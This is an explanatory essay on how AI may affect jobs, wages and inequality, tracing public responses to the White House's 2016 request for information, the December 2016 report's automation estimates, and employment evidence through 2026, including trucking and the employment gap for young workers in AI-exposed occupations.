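# Artificial intelligence, jobs and inequality: the White House's 2016 question and the debate through 2026

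## What the White House asked in 2016 and how the public answered

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do tasks that otherwise require human perception, language or judgment. Economists have argued about machines, jobs and wages since the early nineteenth century. AI gave them more to argue about in the 2010s, when software began to recognize images and speech about as well as people do and companies started testing self-driving cars. Factory workers had seen machines take over their work before, but clerks, lawyers and truck drivers had mostly used machines that needed a person to run them.

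In 2016 the Obama administration asked the public what AI would mean for the country through a request for information (RFI), a notice in which a US agency invites comments. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, published *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) on June 27 and accepted replies of up to 2,000 words by web form, fax or mail until July 22. OSTP listed eleven topics, the fourth of which was "the social and economic implications of AI". It had no sub-questions, so respondents decided what it covered, and their answers range from unemployment to brain implants. OSTP mentioned workers explicitly only under topic 10, where it gave faster training for people on low and moderate incomes as an example of what prizes might encourage. Some respondents cite nine topics because the White House web form had a shorter list, but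 topic 4 is the same in both. OSTP also co-hosted a series of public workshops that year, including one on topic 4's theme.

On September 6, Felten and Lyons (2016), both OSTP officials, announced the release of 161 responses from individuals, academics, nonprofit groups and companies. The Executive Office of the President drew on the initiative's public outreach for its December 2016 report on AI and the economy.

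The responses came from people who had heard of the request and cared enough to write, so they are not a poll. The entry numbers in White House OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which collects the responses, also don't match the number of respondents. Two respondents appear twice with identical texts, and another has three consecutive entries, one per topic. A programmer who learned of the request two days before the deadline used one entry to ask for more time and a second to supply an email address. Somebody signed as Master Yoda of the Jedi Order. The collection does offer a range of arguments, some of them from people who were building the technology.

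### The terms, in one office

Respondents often switched, without saying so, between machines taking over part of a job and machines eliminating the job. Economists distinguish the two. For example, a clerk who handles suppliers' bills at a building materials company types invoices into the ledger, checks them against orders, phones suppliers about mistakes and decides which odd-looking bills the manager should see. Economists call each of these a *task*, and all of them together the *occupation* of accounts clerk.

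*Automation* means that a machine does a task a person used to do, as when the company buys software that reads invoices and enters them in the ledger. *Augmentation* means that a person still does the task but becomes more productive at it, as when the software drafts letters to suppliers and the clerk corrects and sends them, getting through twice as many in a morning. *Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If AI could do or speed up six of the clerk's ten tasks, the exposure is 60 percent, but that number alone isn't enough to predict whether the clerk will have a job next year.

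*Displacement* is the loss of a job because a machine has taken over its tasks. If a company replaces three of its four clerks with bookkeeping software, those three have been displaced. The company might instead use the cheaper bookkeeping to serve more customers and keep all four, so an occupation can have high exposure and little displacement. The company may also want fewer people who type and another accountant who can audit the software's output. Economists call it *skill-biased technical change* when technology raises the demand for more-skilled workers relative to less-skilled ones, which usually widens the pay gap between them.

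The last term, *labor share*, is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. The same fraction can be calculated for one company. Suppose the company earns $1 million a year after paying its suppliers and spends $600,000 of that on wages. If three clerks who each make $40,000 leave and earnings stay the same, wages fall to $480,000, and the workers' share drops from 60 to 48 percent (ignoring the price of the software). The national labor share doesn't necessarily fall too, since the clerks may find work elsewhere.

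### The case for restraint

Some respondents thought the alarm about AI was exaggerated and feared that it would shape policy. The Niskanen Center (2016), a Washington think tank, answered only topic 4. It wrote that a technology that looks like magic invites wild speculation, and that AI "is unlikely to herald the end times".

The economic argument for restraint starts from the premise that AI takes over tasks and seldom whole occupations. DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory whose program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol that spring, made this argument in a text included in White House OSTP's compilation. It thought AI would need several more decades before it could interpret what it perceives using the social and cultural context that human judgment relies on. Until then, it argued, AI was best used as a tool for experts, and people in many sectors would do the same jobs more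 effectively. It expected some skills to lose value and new kinds of jobs to appear, as with earlier technologies. It therefore proposed a modest remedy, investment in digital and creative skills.

Kim Rees of the design firm Periscopic gave a concrete example of the mechanism. A chatbot had recently been helping people contest parking tickets. Rees imagined extending it into an assistant for public defenders, the lawyers the state provides to people who cannot afford one. The assistant would do research and suggest arguments, leaving the lawyer more time for strategy and for the client. Public defenders have far more cases than they can handle, so every hour the software saves goes to somebody who is already waiting. The clerk's company, by contrast, has a fixed number of invoices, so a clerk who works twice as fast may leave less work for the others. Augmentation protects jobs where people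 want more of the service than they are getting. Care of the elderly is another such case. The robotics company CloudMinds said that one American in seven was elderly, that the figure would reach one in five by 2040, and that there were too few trained carers.

Another argument for restraint is that delaying AI could hurt the people it would help. Henry Claypool, of a disability policy center at the University of California, San Francisco, asked OSTP not to let a long list of fears dominate the debate. Claypool thought the people with the most to gain from AI, such as those who need help getting out of bed or preparing a meal, were the least likely to have a voice in that debate. Tuna Oezer of the company System AI warned that raising the minimum wage, though well meant, could backfire by giving employers a reason to automate low-skill jobs sooner.

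Commercial interest does not explain the differences between these answers very well. DeepMind had a product to defend, but OpenAI and GoodAI were also building AI, and they told the White House that it would destroy jobs on a large scale.

### Retraining, and the speed it would need

Other respondents accepted that work would continue but worried about the people who would have to change occupation. Andrew Olney of the University of Memphis thought the implications were "largely the same" as those of the past century of automation, and concluded that the country would increasingly need to educate and retrain its workforce. Oezer was optimistic about jobs and living standards in the long run, but expected some low-skill work to become obsolete and thought government programs might have to help people make the transition. Both respondents assumed skill-biased technical change, in which demand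 shifts toward more skilled workers, and assumed that public money would help workers gain the skills they needed.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that works on digital rights, argued that government had to begin preparing at once because AI would spread rapidly while processes, standards and skills change slowly (CDT, 2016). This is a stronger argument than a general plea for education because it does not depend on AI being unusually capable. Even a modest technology can do considerable harm if it arrives in two years and training for the jobs it creates takes four. The clerk's employer can install invoice software in a few weeks, but the clerk cannot become an accountant in that time and may have rent to pay while training.

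That gap is also where retraining alone is least adequate. Richard Mallah, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, expected AI to eliminate jobs faster than the economy could create new ones, and faster than workers could retrain for jobs of similar standing or pay. The comparison of pay matters because a clerk who ends up stacking shelves is employed but has still lost a good deal. Mallah proposed creating support programs before anyone needed them, setting the support at or near zero, and raising it as job losses appeared. A government could do this without first deciding whose forecast to believe, and it would have spent little if the losses never came. Mallah did not say which statistic should determine the level of support, which is an important omission because unemployment can rise for many reasons and officials would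 have to distinguish displacement by AI from an ordinary recession.

### Income for people whose work has gone

The bluntest answer to topic 4 was three sentences from Respondent 15, who signed as "Concerned Truck Driver". The driver wrote that AI research would automate truck driving, one of the most common jobs in the country, and that unemployment could not then stay below its level in the 2008 crisis. The driver said this "cannot happen" and told readers to "heed this warning or suffer the consequences", but did not suggest what drivers might do instead.

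Trucking was the standard example in 2016, but the figures for it deserve some caution because sources counted differently. Chris Nicholson of the AI company Skymind counted 3.5 million truckers and more than 5 million people in related jobs. OpenAI also used the 3.5 million figure. Chris Niccolls, who ran a business website, counted 1.8 million drivers of heavy trucks and reached 5 million only by adding bus, taxi and private drivers. He also reported that the average trucker was 55 years old and that the industry was already short 50,000 drivers. An occupation that is aging and cannot recruit can shrink considerably through retirement before anyone is forced out.

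The strongest statement of mass displacement came from OpenAI, then a young research laboratory. Ian Goodfellow submitted it on the organization's behalf, together with colleagues and the journalist Jack Clark. OpenAI argued that earlier technology had replaced old jobs with new ones, as when car maintenance replaced horse care, but that AI would end with "most people becoming permanently unemployable". It admitted that it could not say when, but argued for acting anyway because jobs could disappear suddenly. New AI techniques could move from research into products within weeks, while industrial research typically took months or years, so a whole occupation might disappear soon after the software was ready. OpenAI wanted governments to plan for a sudden, large rise in the number of working-age adults outside the labor market, as they do for natural disasters and terrorist attacks, but it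 did not say what the plan should contain.

Niccolls argued that technology had taken 150 years to replace people in agriculture and 50 in manufacturing, and that on this trend it would take 15 to replace the 60 million Americans whose jobs consist of comparing information and making decisions. More than 30 million would lose their work within five years, before the economy had time to create other jobs. Two historical cases are weak evidence for a trend, but the forecast is easy to check because it has half of these jobs gone by 2021. Niccolls still did not want to slow the technology. Traffic accidents had killed 32,719 Americans in 2013, and Niccolls thought saving such lives mattered more than preserving jobs, including those of the lawyers, nurses and repair-shop workers who depend on accidents for work.

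Several respondents who expected large job losses suggested *basic income*, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Nicholson proposed exploring it alongside Danish "flexicurity", which lets employers dismiss workers easily but supports those workers generously while they job-hunt or retrain. Nicholson argued that past governments had responded too weakly to upheavals in the labor market, and expected drug use, suicides and political instability to rise in the hardest-hit places. Daniel Weiss, who signed as an "unemployed armchair political scientist", saw the payment as one part of a new order in which income no longer depended on work, and housing, health care and college were free. Weiss expected a benevolent AI to identify inequality as the source of many social ills, and feared mainly that elites would refuse its advice.

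Richard Brouse, a retired IBM employee, proposed the most developed plan for financing a basic income in the White House OSTP's compilation. He argued that most household spending comes from jobs, so businesses lose customers if jobs become uncertain, which made basic income necessary "for Capitalism, too". Two modest taxes, one on businesses' gross revenue and one on all personal income, would go into a separate fund modeled on Social Security and used only for basic income. Everybody would contribute by earning or spending and receive a share, which Brouse thought most people would consider fair.

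Taxing revenue is a shrewd choice. Social Security relies mainly on a tax on wages, so its income falls when employers need fewer people. The building-materials company has the same revenue whether a clerk or a program handles its bills, so Brouse's fund would keep its income if software replaced workers. But a revenue tax applies whether or not a business makes money. A 1 percent tax would take half the profit of a grocer who keeps two cents of each dollar of sales, and a product that passes through five companies would be taxed five times. Brouse called funding the hardest part and proposed neither tax rates nor the size of the payment.

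Tom Flahive, a consultant, preferred a guaranteed income financed by a tax on AI companies that rose with the number of workers their systems displaced. Makers of collision-avoidance systems, for example, would pay for the car repair workers who lost work because there were fewer crashes. Someone would have to count those workers and attribute each one's loss to a product, which seems hard to do in practice. The tax would also be heaviest on the system that prevented the most crashes. Brouse's broad tax avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on who displaced whom.

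### Ownership and power

Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University with a doctorate in AI from MIT, asked what happens when advances in AI "allow us to replace labor completely with capital". In the office example, the labor share would fall to zero. Finlayson's illustration was Uber, which was then proposing a fleet of driverless cars. Taxi fares are spread among many drivers in many towns, but with a driverless fleet they could go to a single company. If other industries followed, a few owners would hold wealth and power on a scale that no existing safeguard was designed for. Finlayson thought this concentration more dangerous than machines running amok, and noted that the people in Silicon Valley who promised benefits for everyone would be at the top. Finlayson wanted substantial funding for social scientists and AI researchers to work out together, before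 the technology arrived, how society should be organized.

Basic income would not fully address this worry. A monthly payment replaces lost wages, but it doesn't change who decides what the machines make and for whom, and people who depend on the payment depend on whoever controls it. Terry Bollinger, who responded as a private individual, argued that work gives people some influence because owners need them to acquire resources, turn them into products and distribute the results. When machines do all of it, he wrote, control "snaps up" to the top by default, and the market loses the variety of human views and needs that made it inventive. Bollinger wanted to give individuals their own capable machines, such as personal robots and 3D printers. GoodAI, a company in Prague, applied a similar idea to governments, urging them to invest in general AI so that they would own a share of the later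 wealth. It expected them to pay that wealth out as basic income if necessary.

Some respondents who were not critics of business also worried about concentration. The XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions and was optimistic about AI in the long term, warned in White House OSTP's compilation that ordinary private investment might concentrate the wealth from AI in large corporations and rich individuals. Michael Richards, who worked for a large software company, expected a widening gap between "the well-educated and moneyed few" and everybody else, and recommended broad education and fair access to the technology. A laboratory owned jointly by Boeing and General Motors was developing an artificial hippocampus, an implant for people with failing memory. Boeing predicted that healthy people would also buy the implant and pass any examination they liked, creating an "Intellectual Divide"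 between those who could afford perfect recall and those who could not. Retraining would do little to close that divide, because people would be buying the skill itself.

### Where the answers part

Much of the disagreement is about how much work AI can take over, and the experts who wrote to OSTP were divided on this. Nick Bostrom, for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, cited a survey in which most AI experts expected that before 2050 machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, a research center at MIT, wrote that nobody had any idea when machines would exceed human intelligence, and that it was unlikely to be soon. Gordon Irlam, who runs a charitable foundation, estimated that if engineers knew how the brain was wired, copying it in chips would cost about $700 an hour in 2016 and, with computing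 costs falling tenfold every eight years, 70 cents an hour by 2040. No worker could live on a wage that competed with that. The estimate depends mostly on the assumption about the brain's wiring, but it does show that a machine must do the work more cheaply than people, as well as be able to do it, before it displaces anybody.

History is a weaker guide to how fast people can adapt than either side supposed. Niccolls put the share of Americans working in agriculture at 70 percent in the 1850s and 2 percent in 2000. Olney could take this as reassurance, since the country found other work. But over 150 years much of the adjustment can happen between generations, as farmers' children choose other trades. Over fifteen years the same people have to change trades in mid-career, and the past century of automation contains few examples of a whole workforce doing that. OpenAI's claim about weeks concerned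 how quickly a technique becomes a product. Employers still have to buy the product, reorganize around it and satisfy regulators, and OpenAI gave no evidence on how long that takes.

The responses also addressed who receives the gains from AI. DeepMind wanted AI to empower as many people as possible "rather than only a privileged few", a goal hardly anyone would oppose. To achieve it, DeepMind and Oezer relied largely on skills and growth, Brouse on taxes, and Bollinger and GoodAI on changing who owns the machines. The choice among these approaches does not follow from a forecast about jobs. If the building-materials company keeps all four clerks and doubles its profit without raising their pay, no one has been displaced, but Finlayson's objection still stands.

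## How the December 2016 report judged the threat to jobs

The White House published its answer on December 20, 2016, a month before the Obama administration left office. Staff from five offices, including OSTP and the president's Council of Economic Advisers, wrote the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) as a follow-up to an October report on AI policy in general. They welcomed AI as a source of productivity growth but expected it to disrupt the livelihoods of millions of people, mostly in low-paid jobs. They argued that institutions and policy would largely determine who benefited.

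A boost from AI would have been welcome, because growth in US output per hour had slowed from 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995 to 1.0 percent a year in the decade after 2005. Jason Furman, who chaired the council, had said that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. The officials conceded that AI had not yet had a large effect on productivity, so the disruption they forecast did not yet appear in national statistics.

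The officials thought it unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years, by the end of 2036. The forecast is compatible with the expert survey that Bostrom had cited to OSTP, which looked ahead to 2050. Much of the economic analysis depends on this forecast. As long as people are better than machines at judgment, creativity and dealing with other people, they can still sell those skills when machines take over other work. The officials separately speculated about a future with little need for workers.

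In the near term, White House officials expected more of the skill-biased technical change that computers had brought, which favored more-skilled workers. Nineteenth-century factories, by contrast, replaced skilled artisans with machines and less-skilled workers, so output per hour rose while some of the best-paid craftsmen lost their trade. Among low-paid jobs, the officials expected automation to reach drivers before housecleaners, because a self-driving car has a definite destination and a set of rules to follow, whereas "clean the house" is a vague instruction.

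### Two estimates from one set of scores

The Executive Office of the President cited estimates that between 9 and 47 percent of jobs were under threat over the next decade or two. Despite the wide range, both figures are based on the same judgments about what machines will be able to do.

The 47 percent figure comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of AI researchers, they picked 70 occupations they felt confident about and read the task descriptions in a database developed for the US Labor Department. They labeled an occupation 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and 0 otherwise.

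That left 632 occupations without a label. The database also rates occupations on nine characteristics that Frey and Osborne considered obstacles to automation, such as finger dexterity, cramped work spaces, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They trained a program on the 70 labeled occupations to learn how the ratings relate to the labels. For each occupation the program combines the nine ratings into a number *f*, and then converts it into a probability of automation:

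P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and an *f* of 0.85 gives about 70 percent, the cutoff for high risk. Occupations above the cutoff employed 47 percent of the 138 million workers in the data, or about 65 million people.

As a check, Frey and Osborne trained the program on half of the labels and had it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given one occupation labeled 1 and another labeled 0, it ranked them correctly about 89 percent of the time. So the labels follow a consistent pattern, but they could still be wrong, because the program was trained and scored on the same people's judgments.

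Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, estimated that 9 percent of jobs were at high risk of automation, both in the United States and on average across 21 members of the OECD, the organization of mostly rich countries that commissioned the paper. They used the existing scores rather than having the technology reassessed, but objected to giving everyone in an occupation the same score. Bookkeeping clerks, for instance, had a score of 98 percent, but only 24 percent of them worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a score of 92 percent, and only 4 percent of them worked that way.

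Arntz and colleagues therefore used a survey in which workers reported what they did on the job. They fitted a regression relating the scores to the workers' tasks, education, pay and other characteristics, and used it to predict a new score for each person. Only 9 percent of American workers scored 70 percent or more.

Some of that drop probably comes from the statistical method rather than from differences between workers. A regression's predictions vary less than the scores that go into it, because they leave out whatever the workers' characteristics fail to explain. The average American's predicted score was 38 percent, and few people were near either extreme. With the cutoff at 70 percent, this narrower spread removes many people from the high-risk group even if their work is no safer. The survey also had only broad occupational codes, so the researchers had to infer which of several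 scores fitted each person. The 9 percent estimate is still a useful correction for differences between workers.

### One occupation through both methods

Suppose 1,000 clerks work in tool-rental shops. Their job has ten tasks: taking bookings, checking identification, drawing up contracts, taking payments, recording returns, sending reminders, updating the stock list, ordering spare parts, advising customers, and settling arguments about damage. Suppose also that machines could do all but the last two.

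If the clerks' occupation had been one of the 70 labeled by hand, Frey and Osborne would have given it a 0, because two of its ten tasks still need a person. If it was one of the other 632, nobody reviewed its tasks, and the program used only the nine ratings, which are averages for the whole occupation. If clerks need about as little originality and persuasion as workers in the occupations labeled 1, the program might give them a 90 percent probability of automation, and all 1,000 would count as at risk.

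Arntz and colleagues would look at the clerks one by one. Perhaps 200 of them work in large depots and spend nearly all day on contracts, payments and returns, while the other 800 work in small shops where advice and arguments take up much of the day. The regression might then predict 75 percent for the depot clerks and 45 percent for the shop clerks. Only the 200 depot clerks, 20 percent of the occupation, would be at risk. The scores are invented, but the cutoff is real. Both calculations assume that machines can do eight of the ten tasks.

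"At risk" meant that automation was technically possible. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Their timeframe was an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and they left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and new jobs. Arntz and colleagues warned that even their 9 percent estimate was not a forecast of job losses, because companies adopt technology slowly and workers can switch to other tasks. In Germany, for example, only 4 percent of firms had started or were about to start projects under the government's flagship program for digital industry.

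The White House was less careful when it described the 9 percent as jobs at risk of being "completely displaced", because machines may well be unable to do the whole job of a worker with a score of 70 percent.

### Low pay and little schooling

The council also matched the occupational scores to wages and got figures of 83 percent for jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31 percent for those paying $20 to $40, and 4 percent for those paying more. In the text, the Executive Office of the President described these as shares of jobs, meaning that 83 percent of the low-paid jobs would come under pressure, but it labeled the chart's axis "median probability of automation".

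The axis is almost certainly right. The council had already published the figures in February 2016, in the annual *Economic Report of the President*. The trade publication CIO covered that report in *U.S. sees robots taking well-paying jobs* and gave the 31 percent as a median probability. The Oxford Martin School (2016), Frey's home institution, quoted another statement about probability from the report, that better-paid occupations had a "substantially lower likelihood of being automated".

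The difference between a median and a share matters when counting jobs. A median of 83 percent means that at least half of the low-paid group is above the 70 percent cutoff, but the share could be well below or above 83 percent. In the middle group, a median of 31 percent means that at most half is above the cutoff, and possibly almost none. Lower-paid groups face a higher risk whether the figures are read as medians or as shares.

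Furth (2016) objected to the wage figures in *The Truth About Low-Wage Jobs and Robots*, two days after the council released them. He argued that a person's chance of losing a job to automation within a lifetime was much lower, because machines were more likely to take over some of a job's tasks than the whole job. By December the White House had added the 9 percent estimate, which partly answers his objection, but it kept the wage figures.

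The White House reported that 44 percent of workers without a high school degree held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree. The 44 percent is too low because, in the results of Arntz and colleagues, it covers only Americans who had finished lower secondary school, and the figure for those with just primary schooling is 100 percent. The figure for high school graduates was 19 percent.

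The wage and education figures both come from the same 70 labels, so they are not separate evidence that low-skilled workers face the most danger. If the Oxford group underestimated how soon software would be able to write or reason, both breakdowns would be wrong in the same direction.

### Counting the drivers

The council made its own estimate for one technology, automated vehicles. It took the number of jobs in each driving occupation and multiplied it by a replacement weight, the share of those jobs that it thought the technology would threaten or substantially alter. Council staff chose the weights using job descriptions, case studies and surveys of existing and planned technologies. School-bus drivers got a low weight because someone still has to look after the children. For heavy truck drivers the weight was 0.8 to 1.0:

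1,678,280 × 0.8 ≈ 1,342,620 jobs
1,678,280 × 1.0 = 1,678,280 jobs

The Executive Office of the President gave these figures for all six groups:

| Drivers | Jobs | Weight | Jobs threatened or altered |
| --- | ---: | --- | --- |
| Transit and intercity bus | 168,620 | 0.6–1.0 | 101,170–168,620 |
| Light truck and delivery | 826,510 | 0.2–0.6 | 165,300–495,910 |
| Heavy truck | 1,678,280 | 0.8–1.0 | 1,342,620–1,678,280 |
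| School and special bus | 505,560 | 0.3–0.4 | 151,670–202,220 |
| Taxi and chauffeur | 180,960 | 0.6–1.0 | 108,580–180,960 |
| Self-employed (ride-sharing) | 364,000 | 0.9–1.0 | 328,000–364,000 |
| Total | 3,723,930 | | 2,196,940–3,089,990 |

(The lower figures add up to 400 more than the printed total, because the council rounded the entry for self-employed drivers.)

This is the source of the headline range of 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs. The range makes no allowance for new jobs, and the council warned that the changes could take years or decades. The council left out people who drive only a little, such as salespeople, reasoning that a self-driving car would give them more time for the rest of their work.

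Heavy truck drivers make up more than half of the total, so the result depends heavily on the weight given to them. If their other duties, such as unloading, protected enough jobs to bring the lower weight down to 0.4, the bottom of the range would fall from 2.2 million to about 1.5 million. The council's count of heavy truck drivers is close to the one Niccolls gave OSTP and less than half the one Skymind and OpenAI used. The council also found that truck and delivery drivers earned more than other workers with the same education and might not get that premium back in another job.

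### Is this more than the usual turnover?

To put the estimates in context, the Executive Office of the President said, without giving a source, that shrinking and closing businesses eliminate about 6 percent of jobs every three months, while other businesses add slightly more. If the figure is right, the comparison is reassuring, because losing 47 percent of jobs evenly over 20 years would mean losing about 0.6 percent a quarter, a tenth of the normal rate. Over ten years, the loss would be about 1.2 percent a quarter.

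I don't think the comparison is very reassuring, though, because ordinary turnover mostly leaves occupations intact. A cook whose restaurant closes can look for work at another restaurant, but a trucker whose employer buys driverless trucks may find other haulage companies doing the same. Employment also grows only by the small difference between jobs added and jobs lost, so losing an extra 0.6 percent a quarter could wipe out that growth unless hiring rose too. The officials acknowledged that much would depend on how fast and how concentrated the losses were. They also cited evidence that displaced workers still earned at least 10 percent less than before ten or more years later, so workers can do badly even when the economy absorbs the turnover.

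A better measure is how quickly employment moves between occupations. Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens calculated this in *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (Economic Policy Institute, 2017), using data compiled by Robert Atkinson and John Wu of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. In the 1940s, 13.4 percent of employment shifted from shrinking occupations to growing ones, compared with 6.3 percent in the 2000s. If all the jobs in the 47 percent estimate disappeared over 20 years and their holders moved to safer occupations, the rate would be about 23 percent a decade, far above anything since 1940. The 9 percent estimate would give less than 5 percent a decade. The choice between the two estimates therefore matters a great deal by this measure, although both look small compared with quarterly turnover.

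### "Technology is not destiny"

The White House argued for policy mainly by comparing the United States with other rich countries. Over four decades they had all used much the same technology, but American inequality was higher and had risen more. The share of prime-age men in the labor force had also fallen more steeply in the United States than in almost any other advanced economy. The White House suggested that institutions might explain the difference. The United States spent 0.1 percent of GDP on programs such as training and job-search assistance, while the other OECD countries spent an average of 0.6 percent.

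The comparison is good evidence that technology alone doesn't set the level of inequality. Countries with access to the same technology may not use it equally, but for robots, at least, the difference in use strengthens the White House's case. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Technology and Innovation* (2016) reported that the United States had fewer robots per worker than Japan or Germany, so heavier use of robots can't explain why it was more unequal.

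The comparison between countries is much weaker evidence for any particular policy. Countries differ in their unions, minimum wages, taxes and schools, and comparing a few of them can't separate the effects of each. The White House's chart of inequality shows the income share of the top 1 percent, and job-search assistance for truckers would hardly change that share. The comparison also covers only computers and industrial robots. Institutions that coped with those might not cope with machines that do most kinds of work.

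The officials also argued that companies choose to develop the technologies they expect to be profitable. Nineteenth-century manufacturers had good reason to replace artisans, who were scarce and expensive. In 2016 the expensive workers were college graduates, and the officials noted that tax software already let less-skilled preparers replace accountants in some situations. This argument fits poorly with their forecast that AI would mainly threaten low-paid workers. If high wages attract automation, the jobs that look safest in the wage figures are also the most profitable to automate, and only technical difficulty protects them.

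### Was there too little automation to worry about?

Several economists thought the discussion focused on the wrong problem. The Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington (CEPR 2017) argued that if robots were replacing workers, output per hour of work should be rising sharply, but the productivity data showed no such rise. Mishel and Bivens made the same point with investment data. Business investment in software grew about 16 percent a year from 1995 to 2002, but only 4 percent a year from 2007 to 2016.

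The Economic Policy Institute was criticizing press coverage of a new study of industrial robots by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, but its argument also applies to the White House's account of inequality. Wages grew across the board in the late 1990s, when automation was fast, and stagnated after 2002, when it was slow. The institute therefore attributed the stagnation to policies on trade, unions, labor standards and unemployment. Even by Acemoglu and Restrepo's own figures, robots eliminated at most 670,000 jobs between 1990 and 2007, about 40,000 a year, and trade with China eliminated about three times as many.

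This seems to me a sound criticism of the claim that robots were already causing mass unemployment, but it tells us less about the future. The White House itself had said that AI had barely affected productivity so far, and Frey and Osborne had pointed out that no historical data existed for technologies that companies had not yet adopted. Mishel and Bivens accepted that rapid automation could outpace job creation, but considered this speculation.

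The main disagreement was over whether computers had already increased inequality. The White House thought they were partly responsible, and cited research by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane that attributed about 60 percent of the shift in demand toward college graduates between 1970 and 1998 to changes in the tasks employers needed. The Economic Policy Institute replied that most wage inequality is between people in the same occupation, which a shift of jobs between occupations can't explain. But technology could still contribute to inequality within an occupation, because its workers often do different tasks. Software that replaces a bookkeeper who only enters invoices may make another bookkeeper, who advises clients, more valuable.

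## What has happened to jobs and wages since

The 2016 forecasts that named a date or an occupation are the easiest to check. Niccolls expected that within five years more than 30 million Americans would lose jobs comparing information and making decisions. US unemployment was 4.7 percent in December 2016, when the White House published its report, and 3.9 percent in December 2021, despite the pandemic. At the end of 2025 it was about 4.4 percent, less than half its peak after the 2008 crisis.

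Employment in truck driving, the standard example of an occupation expected to disappear, has grown. The White House counted 1.68 million heavy truck drivers in 2015, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted just over 2 million in 2023, about a fifth more. The number of light truck and delivery drivers rose from 827,000 to roughly a million. Bus and taxi drivers are harder to compare because the bureau has since changed those categories.

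Driverless vehicles have arrived, mostly as city taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had about 2,500 of them in late 2025, and the trucking company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in May of that year. If each Waymo car did the work of three drivers, the fleet would replace 7,500 jobs, or 1.4 percent of the 545,000 taxi, chauffeur and ride-sharing jobs in the White House table. A fleet five times as large would replace 7 percent. This does not refute the White House estimate, which had no deadline and included jobs that the technology would only change. But a program set up in 2016 to retrain truckers displaced by the technology would have had few people to train.

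### Office work near the top

The 2016 ranking, which put low-paid workers in the most danger, was based on the assumption that originality and persuasion were hard for machines. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a *language model*, a program that learns to write from enormous quantities of text. Software that produces text, images or code on request is called *generative AI*, and much of its output is the kind of thing office workers produce.

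Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, worked out a measure of exposure for language models. Human raters and the model GPT-4 judged whether a model could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. A task counts fully if the model can do this alone and half if it would need additional software:

exposure = (tasks with the model alone + 0.5 × tasks with extra software) / all tasks

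Eloundou and colleagues measured a job's exposure as the share of its tasks that an AI model could help a worker do in half the time, with tasks that also needed extra software counted as half. If a model alone halves the time on four of an accounts clerk's ten tasks, and needs extra software to do so on another four, the clerk's exposure is (4 + 2) / 10, or 60 percent. They estimated that about 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent had at least half. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed, whereas the White House had ranked lower-paid ones as more exposed.

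The reversal is not complete. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of US payrolls, sorts occupations into fifths by this measure. College graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Yet bookkeeping clerks, bank tellers and receptionists have fairly high exposure, while lawyers and financial managers have relatively low exposure for jobs that can be done from home. Frey and Osborne had also put bookkeeping clerks at high risk, so they were right about some office jobs, though for reasons that had little to do with language models.

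Usage follows the newer ranking reasonably well. Statistics Canada found that 35.9 percent of workers had used generative AI at work in the year to March 2026, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?* The share was 53.8 percent in highly exposed occupations where AI tends to complement people, such as doctors and engineers, and 14.2 percent in low-exposure occupations such as the skilled trades. These figures include anyone who used a tool at least once, so they don't measure how much work people did with it.

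### The gap among beginners

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford have the most detailed US evidence on employment. They use records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, for firms that appear every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together these firms employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. Starting from November 2022, they compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same age group.

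Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in those two fifths is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This is the gap in the title of the summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

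The 19 percent measures how far young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen behind their employment in other jobs, not the share of jobs lost. Suppose that 100 young people have work, 50 of them in exposed offices and 50 elsewhere. The offices then hire five fewer beginners than they lose, and those five become electricians' apprentices. Now 45 work in offices and 55 elsewhere. Office employment is 18 percent below the 55 it would have reached by keeping pace, but 100 young people still have work. Each of the five widens the gap twice, by lowering office employment and by raising employment elsewhere.

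The real figures are slightly worse than this, because growth in other occupations did not quite make up for the decline. In 2022, about 57 of every 100 young workers were in the exposed occupations. An 11 percent fall reduced that number to about 51, while 10 percent growth raised the other 43 to about 47, for a total of 98. This 2 percent loss barely affects the overall figures because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample.

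Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell behind because employers hired fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which these workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, by at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. This isn't displacement in the strict sense, since most of the young people affected were never hired into these jobs.

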